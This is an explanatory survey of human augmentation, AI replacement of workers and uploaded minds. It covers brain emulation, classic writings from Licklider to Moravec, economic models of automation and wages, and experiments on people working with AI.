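# Human augmentation, replacement by advanced AI, and posthuman minds

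## What augmentation, replacement and posthuman minds mean

Human augmentation is the use of technology to increase what a person can do. It includes ordinary software and devices that connect a brain to a computer. Writers on advanced AI have long proposed it as a way for people to keep pace with machines. They also discuss replacement, in which AI would take over the work entirely, and posthuman minds, which would be human minds that continue as software and grow well beyond their present abilities.

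A simple proof illustrates how these differ. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. With an AI tool, she states the problem, the program suggests comparing the triangle with its mirror image, and she checks that the two match and accepts the proof. With a brain implant, she finds the proof herself, electrodes record her brain activity as she tries to speak, and a computer turns that activity into text. A more ambitious implant, still hypothetical, would also feed the results of calculations back into her brain. With AI alone, a program receives the statement and returns a proof, and no mathematician takes part. Finally, the mathematician might exist as an upload, which is software that reproduces the workings of her particular brain closely enough to tackle the problem as she would have.

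The AI tool and the implant are augmentation, because the person still does part of the task. The implant is also a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals into it. The AI working alone is replacement, which means that a machine does a task, a job or a social role without the person who used to do it. The upload is harder to classify. It looks like replacement to the university that employed the mathematician, because software now does a living person's job, but if the upload is the same person as the mathematician, she is still doing her own job.

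Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, so the ability to prove any theorem would not be enough to qualify a program. A posthuman is a being descended from or modelled on humans whose capacities far exceed the present human range. An upload that thinks a thousand times faster than a human and has a far larger memory is probably posthuman, but one that thinks at ordinary human speed is not.

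### Neurons, simulations and emulations

Both implants and uploads depend on how brain cells signal. A neuron has a cell body, thin branches called dendrites that take in signals, and a longer fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. An axon meets another neuron at a synapse, usually across a tiny gap. The sending cell releases a chemical into the gap, which opens or closes channels in the receiving cell's membrane. This changes the flow of charged atoms through the membrane and so shifts the voltage across it. Some of these chemicals, such as glutamate, push the receiving cell towards firing, while others, such as GABA, hold it back. The cell body combines these effects. *Modeling homosynaptic and heterosynaptic plasticity with a single neuromemristive synapse* gives typical figures of about −70 millivolts for a cell at rest and about −55 for the threshold at which it fires an all-or-none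 electrical pulse. This pulse, called an action potential or "spike", runs down the axon to the next synapses. Some neurons instead share current directly, through protein pores at electrical synapses, as *Communication Networks in the Brain* explains.

*Biological function simulation in neuromorphic devices* puts the human nervous system at up to 86 billion neurons, nearly all of them in the brain, and *Bioinspired organic materials for seamless neurohybrid interfaces* gives an estimate of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses. The tenfold range in the synapse estimate suggests how far researchers are from a human connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them.

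Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring would leave a lot out. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopy, the usual mapping method, captures little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors receive them, and these determine how strongly one neuron drives the next. Simulations of the fruit fly's whole brain already use its real wiring, but such models still mostly omit the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave.

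The word "simulation" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, contrast it with "emulation", and they give a formal version of the difference. Treat the brain as a system in some state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that also takes in the senses' input I, and which produces behaviour O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

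A model with its own state X and rule F simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A simulation can therefore match the brain's outputs through a different process, while an emulation must reproduce the brain's own process at whatever level of detail its builders have chosen.

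Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start in very slightly different states soon behave differently. They suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy might then act differently from the original, but it would do something the original might well have done.

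Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns to imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, since many different brains could have produced the same pages.

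Sandberg and Bostrom also assume, as does later work on uploading, that people could build an emulator without understanding how a brain produces thought. The builders would need only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes. If so, uploading would be mainly a problem of measurement and computing power. Experts still disagree about which parts to include. Some would stop at neurons and synapses, while others would go down to single molecules or include the rest of the body.

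### Partners and successors

Ideas about people and thinking machines go back to two groups of texts that began in the 1960s. One group is about making people more capable. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960), an American psychologist, described tracking his working hours in 1957 and finding that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one proves little, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would test the models, plot the graphs and do the other routine work in between.

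Licklider distinguished this partnership from incomplete automation. In some large control systems of his day, engineers had tried to remove the operators and kept them only for the functions they could not automate. The operators were there "more to help than to be helped". They still did part of the task, so this counts as augmentation under the definition above, though it fits awkwardly. A job can shift from partnership to incomplete automation with no obvious break.

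Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and making similar errors. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he wrote that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

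In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set the broader aim of increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect placing walls and windows on a screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the building from any angle and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes the design decisions throughout. Engelbart thought that people's effectiveness depended on four things a culture supplies (artifacts, language, methods and training) and was rarely limited by their intelligence. An improvement in any of the four could lead to improvements in the others. If he was right, people who are given a powerful tool without new methods and training should gain much less from it than they could.

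The other group of texts is about machines that surpass people. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes his central argument at length. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not explain how to make it docile. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, which did not happen. He also expected it to use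 vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly how the leading AI systems now work.

The roboticist Hans Moravec disliked the prospect of people staring stupidly at machines while the machines explained their discoveries in baby talk. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated how much computing a brain does. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to calculate each one, which makes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise multiplier and arrived at 10 trillion instructions per second. This estimate is very rough, and it covers only the computing needed to reproduce the brain's results, however the brain produces them.

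He then described an operation in which a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models that layer. The patient holds a button that switches between the program and the living tissue. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes in a new body. The patient could then run a thousand times faster, make copies of themselves and exchange memories with other people, which would make them posthuman. But the button tests only whether the program's output can replace the tissue's. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, that is evidence of a good simulation. It would take more evidence to show that the program also works the same way internally as the tissue.

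In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec suggested a gentler route to uploading that starts with an implant. A surgeon cuts the bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves and connects both ends to a computer. At first the computer only passes signals between the halves. Then it learns to predict those signals and adds its own, and as the brain fails with age, it takes over the lost functions. Augmentation gradually becomes uploading, and no one could say exactly when the change happened.

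Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users could do so together, people could be joined so closely to computers that they count as superhuman, or biology could improve the human brain. He called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it probably easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Vinge thus saw the tools that Licklider and Engelbart had proposed to help human thinkers as another way to bring about the event Good had described. He had hoped this way would be safer but could not conclude that it was. He thought that amplifying a few individuals might create a sinister elite, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that had evolved by fighting.

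Vinge also thought that a brain-machine link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works. Adding a fast new channel to the existing senses would be far harder still. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His phrase "Post-Human era" is broader than "posthuman" as defined above, because it covers anything that might follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence, including a world in which humans are extinct.

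A fast link may not be enough. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, assumes that an implant can add to the brain's processing capacity without limit. But some decisions, such as consenting to something, must remain the person's own. Kitamura assumes that the brain itself has to do the processing that settles these, and that it cannot exchange information with the machine faster than its own capacity allows. The capacity for such decisions therefore has a fixed ceiling, however powerful the implant becomes. The model has no data behind it, and its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the brain itself must settle these decisions. If that assumption is right, augmented people can be expected to fall behind AI in the decisions they most want to keep. Anyone persuaded by Moravec's operation would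 reject it, since on his view the computer's share of the thinking belongs to the person as much as the brain's share does.

### AI in late 2026 and the evidence about what comes next

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models can carry out long projects without human help, individually or in large teams, and often complete programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics on their own. At the leading AI companies, they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, the activity Good's argument depends on. They do not yet outperform the best experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, so they are not superintelligent in the sense used here.

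Several kinds of evidence bear on whether people will keep up from here, but none addresses the question directly. Economists use models to estimate what would happen to wages and jobs if machines could do certain tasks at a certain cost, and the estimates are only as reliable as those assumptions. Controlled experiments can show that AI caused a change in someone's work, but only for particular tasks and the AI models available at the time. Employment records cover far more people, but they make it much harder to separate the effects of AI from everything else that affects the labour market. An experiment can find that AI speeds up a job while the records show no change in how many people hold it, and both can be correct.

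Clinical trials show what brain implants do for patients, but not what they might do for healthy people. Laboratory work on mapping and preserving brains tests whether the physical steps towards uploading a mind are possible. It cannot settle whether the upload would be conscious or the same person as the original. Only philosophical argument addresses those questions. Surveys record what experts expect, based on these trials, experiments and arguments.

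Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate what AI can do from how widely people deploy it and how far it changes society. In one large survey they cite, AI researchers' median date for machines that beat humans at every task was 69 years earlier than their median date for the full automation of labour. But agreeing on definitions would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

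## Economic models of machines that assist or replace workers

Machines can raise or lower the value of an hour of someone's work. Economists call machines and labour complements when having more machines raises the value of an extra hour of labour, and substitutes when a machine can take the worker's place. A production function is a formula for the output Y that an economy gets from machines K and labour L. If the function is Y = √(K × L), quadrupling the machines doubles what an extra hour of labour adds to output. If it is Y = K + L, an extra hour adds one unit however many machines there are. In a competitive market the wage equals what the last hour adds, so more machines raise wages under the first formula and leave them unchanged under the second.

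AI could move a real economy from complements towards substitutes. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, split all work into tiny tasks, every one of which the economy needs. Machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can perform every task people can, which makes Φ equal to 1. As long as labour is scarcer than machines, output is

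Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here A is overall productivity, and σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. In their simulations Korinek and Suh set σ to 0.5, meaning not very well, and the formula then reduces to

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L]

With ten units of machines, one unit of labour and A = 1, it gives these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
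|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The number of machines and their productivity at any task they can do are the same in every row. As the share of tasks that machines can do grows, the wage rises at first, because plentiful machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the others, which the economy still needs. Beyond about 70 per cent, the wage falls because too many workers crowd into too few tasks. At about 91 per cent, labour stops being scarce. Some people go back to tasks that machines can do equally well, and an hour of labour earns exactly what a machine earns.

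Labour's share of output falls from 100 to 65 per cent between the first row and the third, while the wage more than quadruples. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove more generally, in *Resolving the automation paradox*, that above a certain labour share, further automation raises wages even as it shrinks that share. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that many indices of "exposure" to AI add up the risk to each task separately, so when the remaining tasks gain in value, these indices overstate how many workers AI will displace.

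Averages also don't show which tasks are automated. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that automating the simple parts of an occupation raises its pay, because fewer people can do the expert work that remains. They argue that pay falls when the expert parts are automated, because more people can then do the job.

### A wage ceiling of $2 an hour

Suppose AI needs $2 worth of computing to do what a bookkeeper does in an hour. A firm that pays her $10 an hour will lose customers to a rival that uses AI, so her wage for bookkeeping cannot stay much above $2 an hour. It need not fall to zero, since each hour she works frees $2 worth of computing for some other use.

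A bookkeeper will still have work to do even if AI is better than she is at everything. Suppose AI can do an hour of her bookkeeping for $2 of computing and an hour of her proofreading for 20 cents. The economy gains more if she keeps the books and leaves the proofreading to AI. Economists call bookkeeping her comparative advantage, but having one does not guarantee that she can live on the pay. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes this point against economists and commentators who find comparative advantage reassuring. The essay puts the chance that human wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are one author's guesses, and they concern only wages. People could still live well on dividends, state benefits or charity.

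*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparative advantage can fail to allocate work correctly when AI carries out several consecutive steps. If AI already does the steps before and after a given step, the extra coordination needed to bring in a person for that step can outweigh the benefit of the person's skill.

### Work that growth depends on

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that AI will become able to do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output can keep growing only if bottleneck work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. This group probably includes producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest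 of the economy grows, and its price does not rise without limit. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples.

He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose instead that one bottleneck task stayed exclusively human. Growing computing power would expand everything else while the supply of human hours stayed the same, so that task would hold back the whole economy. Its value would climb until spending computing on it paid off. Once this has happened to every bottleneck, and if there is no supplementary work, output becomes

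Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power and H is all human labour, measured by the computing it would take to replace it. This is the sum K + L again, and people earn what they save in computing, as the bookkeeper does. Supplementary jobs that stay human pay less than this ceiling. If they paid more, firms would automate them.

Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero as computing grows. That limit may be far off. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all today's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one brain. If AI needs as much computing as a brain does, today's computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. AI may need far less for many jobs, in which case labour's share would shrink sooner.

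Restrepo also argues that total wages end up no lower than they were before AI. He considers moving a representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. Competitive markets already arrange work efficiently, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore add at least as much to output in the AI economy as they would produce in the zone, and their wages equal what they add.

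But Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no computing at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on his chapter, object that today's workers start from partial automation, and they consider a gain for workers much less certain. In the table above, the wage under full automation is 1.0, the same as under no automation. This satisfies Restrepo's guarantee but is less than a quarter of the peak wage. His result can therefore be true even if wages fall far below their current level.

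Restrepo finds that if a shortage of computing power holds automation back, wages change gradually and workers have time to move between tasks. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay.

### Four scenarios for wages

Korinek and Suh simulate how wages might behave along the way. Their scenarios differ in how hard the hardest human tasks are to automate.

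| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

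The recovery in the last row happens because investors keep building machines. Once there are enough of them, the tasks that only people can do become scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment. If some tasks always remain human, their parameters imply that long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 per cent a year, wages collapse. The business-as-usual rate is far below both figures, so in this model somewhat faster automation would help workers.

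The predicted size of the collapse is less reliable. With the starting values Korinek and Suh use, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, which is their value for A. They assume that a person and a unit of machinery are equally productive at any task both can do, and a different assumption would give a different floor. They also hold A constant in these scenarios. When they let AI automate research too, A rises, and wages can grow again even after a collapse.

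### When the assumptions fail

The $2 ceiling holds only if firms can buy more computing when they want it, no law reserves the work for people, and buyers do not care whether a person or a machine did it.

If the supply of computing cannot grow, firms bid up its price. The bookkeeper's ceiling might then be $20. Thompson and colleagues think this limit could matter for a long time. They report that ordinary microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018, and that growing spending produced most of the recent gains in AI. They also cite an analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper than machines for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

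A shortage of something else, such as land or energy, has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's essay adds land to a standard production function. If land's exponent is 0.1, doubling both labour and machines on the same land lowers wages by about 7 per cent, and ten doublings halve them, unless technology improves fast enough to compensate. In Korinek and Suh's version, a fixed resource of similar importance makes wages peak after about ten years, even under business as usual. Scarce land also weakens Restrepo's guarantee, because workers in a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise.

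Legally protecting jobs from automation can keep wages up, but it reduces output. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps human by choice, such as those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs". They also calculate that, in the baseline AGI scenario, a government that cared only about wages would let automation run freely for 14 years and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing exponentially. The lost output would be small at first, but eventually the economy would forgo almost everything it could have produced.

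Buyers who care whether the worker is human change the result most directly. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle spectators pay to see. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* makes the same case for concerts, where human performers are part of the product. Restrepo answers that enough computing can make up for a missing "human touch", and that few parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system just because it wasn't human. This argument is persuasive for medicine, where people want the cure, but much less so for sport.

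Even a small demand for work done by humans could eventually raise wages. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* considers an economy where labour's share of income falls from 25 to 5 per cent because people keep only the jobs that buyers want a human to do. World output then doubles every 27 months. At that pace, growth would make up for labour's smaller share in five or six years, and wages would then rise above their old level.

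### Can firms and governments choose augmentation?

The models mostly take progress in AI as given, but Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that people can steer it. When AI augments workers, firms still need them, so the workers can insist on a share of the gains. If AI imitates workers instead, they come to depend on whoever controls the machines and may lack the power to change that. Brynjolfsson names this trap after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

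He also thinks augmentation creates more wealth than automation does. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would no longer have had to work, but they would have had only the goods of their time, such as clay pots, and no modern medicine. Robot cashiers would have saved bookshops a little money, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

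Brynjolfsson blames the bias towards automation on researchers, managers and governments. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know such abilities are possible. Managers find it easier to cut a known cost than to reorganise a business. In 2021, the US government taxed wages at up to 37 per cent but long-term capital gains at up to 20 per cent. He would remove this tax advantage and subsidise training, but not slow technology down. *Study* (Dizikes 2026), an MIT News article, supports part of his diagnosis. It reports research finding that, since 1980, US firms have often aimed automation at workers who earned a wage premium rather than at the tasks where it would raise productivity most. If so, policy could improve on firms' choices.

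*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the line between automation and augmentation is vague and that economists have hardly tested it. Korinek and Suh's model partly supports this objection. In the first table, each row has more tasks automated than the row above, yet the wage more than quadruples over the early rows. Nobody could tell from a machine's design alone whether it would raise or lower wages. Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that the distinction is "trickier in practice", which is partly why he prefers broad taxes and training to rules about particular technologies.

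Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model AI tools that augment workers without automating any tasks. They find that better tools can raise productivity while either increasing or reducing wage inequality.

Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation is strong while people can still do something that AI cannot. He notes that 60 per cent of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and that a study of 950 occupations found none in which machine learning could do every task. The study predates today's AI, which can do far more of those tasks. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for AI, for example, consists of defining a goal, reading a result and judging it. An AI that can do all the old tasks can therefore do a new job as soon as the job exists. Once AI can do this, a firm that chooses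 augmentation pays more than its rivals for the same work. Governments could still protect jobs, but only by accepting the growing loss of output that Brynjolfsson hopes to avoid.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson has also asked what would happen to wages if the machines were copies of people. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of "ems", his word for uploads. Its central argument goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) and starts with an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her job or possessions but would already know contract law. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can borrow the money for its own hardware and repay it.

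An uploaded lawyer has reason to agree to another copy of herself as long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest pay she would accept. Wages therefore fall to the lowest pay that any competent lawyer willing to be copied would accept. Even if most uploads refused on principle, wages would still fall, because copies of the few who agreed could fill every vacancy.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said the resulting wage would be the sum of the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever it takes to get two good ems to compete for the work. If training one lawyer costs $100,000 and 1,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, training adds one cent an hour to a hardware cost of, say, $1. A rare skill would then earn almost nothing extra. According to a passage from the book quoted in Econlib's review, employers would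 hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, because lawyers would no longer cost more.

Hanson explicitly assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they do not organise to avoid competing. In 1994 he suggested that a family of copies might agree to limit its numbers to keep its wages up. This could work for a skill that only one family has, but any outsider with the same skill could undercut it. A legal limit on copying would also raise wages wherever governments could enforce it. The Econlib reviewer praises the economics but finds many of the book's claims overconfident and complains that Hanson neglects the welfare of biological humans. Hanson's answer for them is to own capital. In his growth model, people who keep a fixed fraction of the world's capital grow rich quickly even as wages collapse.

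His 1994 scenario also assumed that AI would remain too hard to build, leaving uploads, or copied brains, as the only source of cheap human-level work. But AI has arrived first, so its price would limit an upload's wage, as it does the bookkeeper's. If an upload's hardware cost $5 an hour and AI could do the same work for $2, the upload could not earn enough to keep itself running.

### Would a chip in the head save a job?

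The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson founded Kernel to build a brain chip that would let people keep up with machines. In the blog post *No Third AI Way*, Hanson calls this mostly a false hope. He allows that governments could reserve some jobs for people if they coordinated strongly enough worldwide. Otherwise, he argues, the question is whether brains are more productive than artificial hardware at any important tasks, and it hardly matters whether that hardware is in a data centre or inside someone's skull.

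Suppose the bookkeeper has an implant that contains the same AI as the data centre and costs the same $2 an hour to run. If her brain adds nothing, a firm will pay her $2 an hour, all of which goes on running the implant. If her brain catches mistakes that would take another 50 cents of computing to find, she can keep 50 cents. Her pay is the same even if the implant is regarded as part of her, as Moravec would regard it, and she is therefore said to do the whole job. Hanson adds that factories can produce hardware quickly, while people take years to grow up, and that hardware may eventually run faster than brains on less energy.

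James Hughes, who debated Hanson on this, expects people to extend their brains with AI tools that serve their own identities. The tools' earnings would then go to the user and could make her rich. But she would earn this money as an owner of hardware, and could collect the same income from a machine in a data centre.

A better reply is to accept Hanson's test and argue that an implant can help brains pass it. A faster link might let a person guide AI in ways a keyboard does not allow, so that the two together do better than AI alone. This is most plausible where the buyer is partly paying for the person's own judgement, as when a patient decides which risks to accept or an audience pays to hear a human improvise. More computing cannot replace the person in these cases, though if Kitamura is right, the person cannot make such decisions faster than the brain allows. In bookkeeping, the advantage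 would last only until AI could find its own mistakes more cheaply than a bookkeeper can.

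## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

Under Hanson's test, a bookkeeper with an implant could keep only the value that her brain added to the AI's work. For some tasks, experiments can measure that value by comparing how people alone, AI alone and people working with AI score on the same cases. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) say the AI has augmented the person if the pair does better than the person alone. They call the result synergy if the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

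A pair can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 100 imaginary patients:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 62 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 23 | 7 |

Working alone, the doctor diagnoses 70 patients correctly and the AI diagnoses 85. When the doctor sees the AI's answer before deciding, she keeps the 62 diagnoses that both got right. She accepts the AI's answer in 15 of the 23 cases where only the AI was right, and keeps her own in 5 of the 8 cases where only she was right. Together they get 62 + 15 + 5 = 82 patients right. That is 12 more than the doctor alone but 3 fewer than the AI alone, so she would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time.

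More generally, if she accepts a fraction a of the AI's helpful corrections and resists a fraction r of its mistakes, the pair gets 62 + 23a + 8r patients right. This exceeds 85 only if 8r is greater than 23(1 − a), which means she must correct more of the AI's errors than she introduces by overruling it when it is right.

If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, AI is worth using as long as the doctor does better with it than without it, even if there is no synergy. But if a hospital is free to use AI alone, and adding a doctor makes the diagnoses less accurate, the hospital needs some other reason to pay for the doctor's time.

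### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. They expressed the effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large improvement (augmentation), but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (no synergy).

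The average combines different results for deciding and creating. The pairs did 0.27 worse than the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The true gain on creative tasks could still be zero, because only 34 effect sizes came from them, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

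Relative ability mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

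They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The formula above points to another reason, which is that a much stronger AI makes few errors for a person to fix, while the person has many chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

In 2026 the same researchers repeated their review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The overall pattern was the same as before. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pairs scored 0.35 lower than the better partner working alone, or 0.20 lower without the outliers.

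The automated process behind these figures could have introduced errors, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the latest models. The baseline is slightly too demanding because it uses whichever partner scored higher in each experiment, and the higher of two scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. This is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, but it would make results from small experiments look worse than they should.

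In most of the experiments in the 2024 review, the AI and the person both worked on the whole decision, and the person had the final say. Only three assigned them separate parts of the task, which is roughly what Licklider proposed in 1960. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs who divided the work showed more augmentation and synergy. This may be the best lead for designing such partnerships, but it is only a correlation. The researchers tested many such features without adjusting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work probably differ from the others in other ways.

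### Doctors with recent models

Medicine has some of the best recent evidence. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a general physician had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases. The researchers then asked 101 general physicians in the United States to write plans for six cases each. The physicians had only conventional resources for two cases, could chat with GPT-5.4 (a 2026 model from OpenAI) for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and left out the inappropriate ones, and potentially harmful errors counted for more.

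Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. Some never opened the chat. Those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges with it and often left its good advice out of their plans. Engelbart would have expected this, because the physicians had a new tool but no new method for using it.

Wu and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the physicians had included the valuable suggestions they omitted. The combined plans would have beaten both the physicians and the AI as they actually performed, so the physicians knew things that the AI missed. But the calculation used specialists' ratings to identify the valuable suggestions, and a physician with a patient has no such ratings. The result is an upper limit on how well physicians and the AI could do together, and nobody has yet shown how to reach it.

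*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports a 2026 experiment in which 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 per cent with an AI model. But they accepted correct advice in only 64.3 per cent of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted incorrect advice in only 64.6 per cent of the cases where they had been right.

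When the AI's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians accepted 77 per cent of its helpful corrections, up from 34 per cent without one. But the share of its mistakes that they resisted fell from 92 per cent to 35 per cent. For the 100 imaginary patients, these rates would give about 82 or 83 correct diagnoses with citations and about 77 without. A citation can therefore raise average accuracy while making doctors worse at catching the AI's errors.

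*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, though they were more likely to when they saw its answer early. They also sometimes failed to adopt the AI's correct diagnosis. How much a doctor defers to AI evidently depends on how and when the advice appears.

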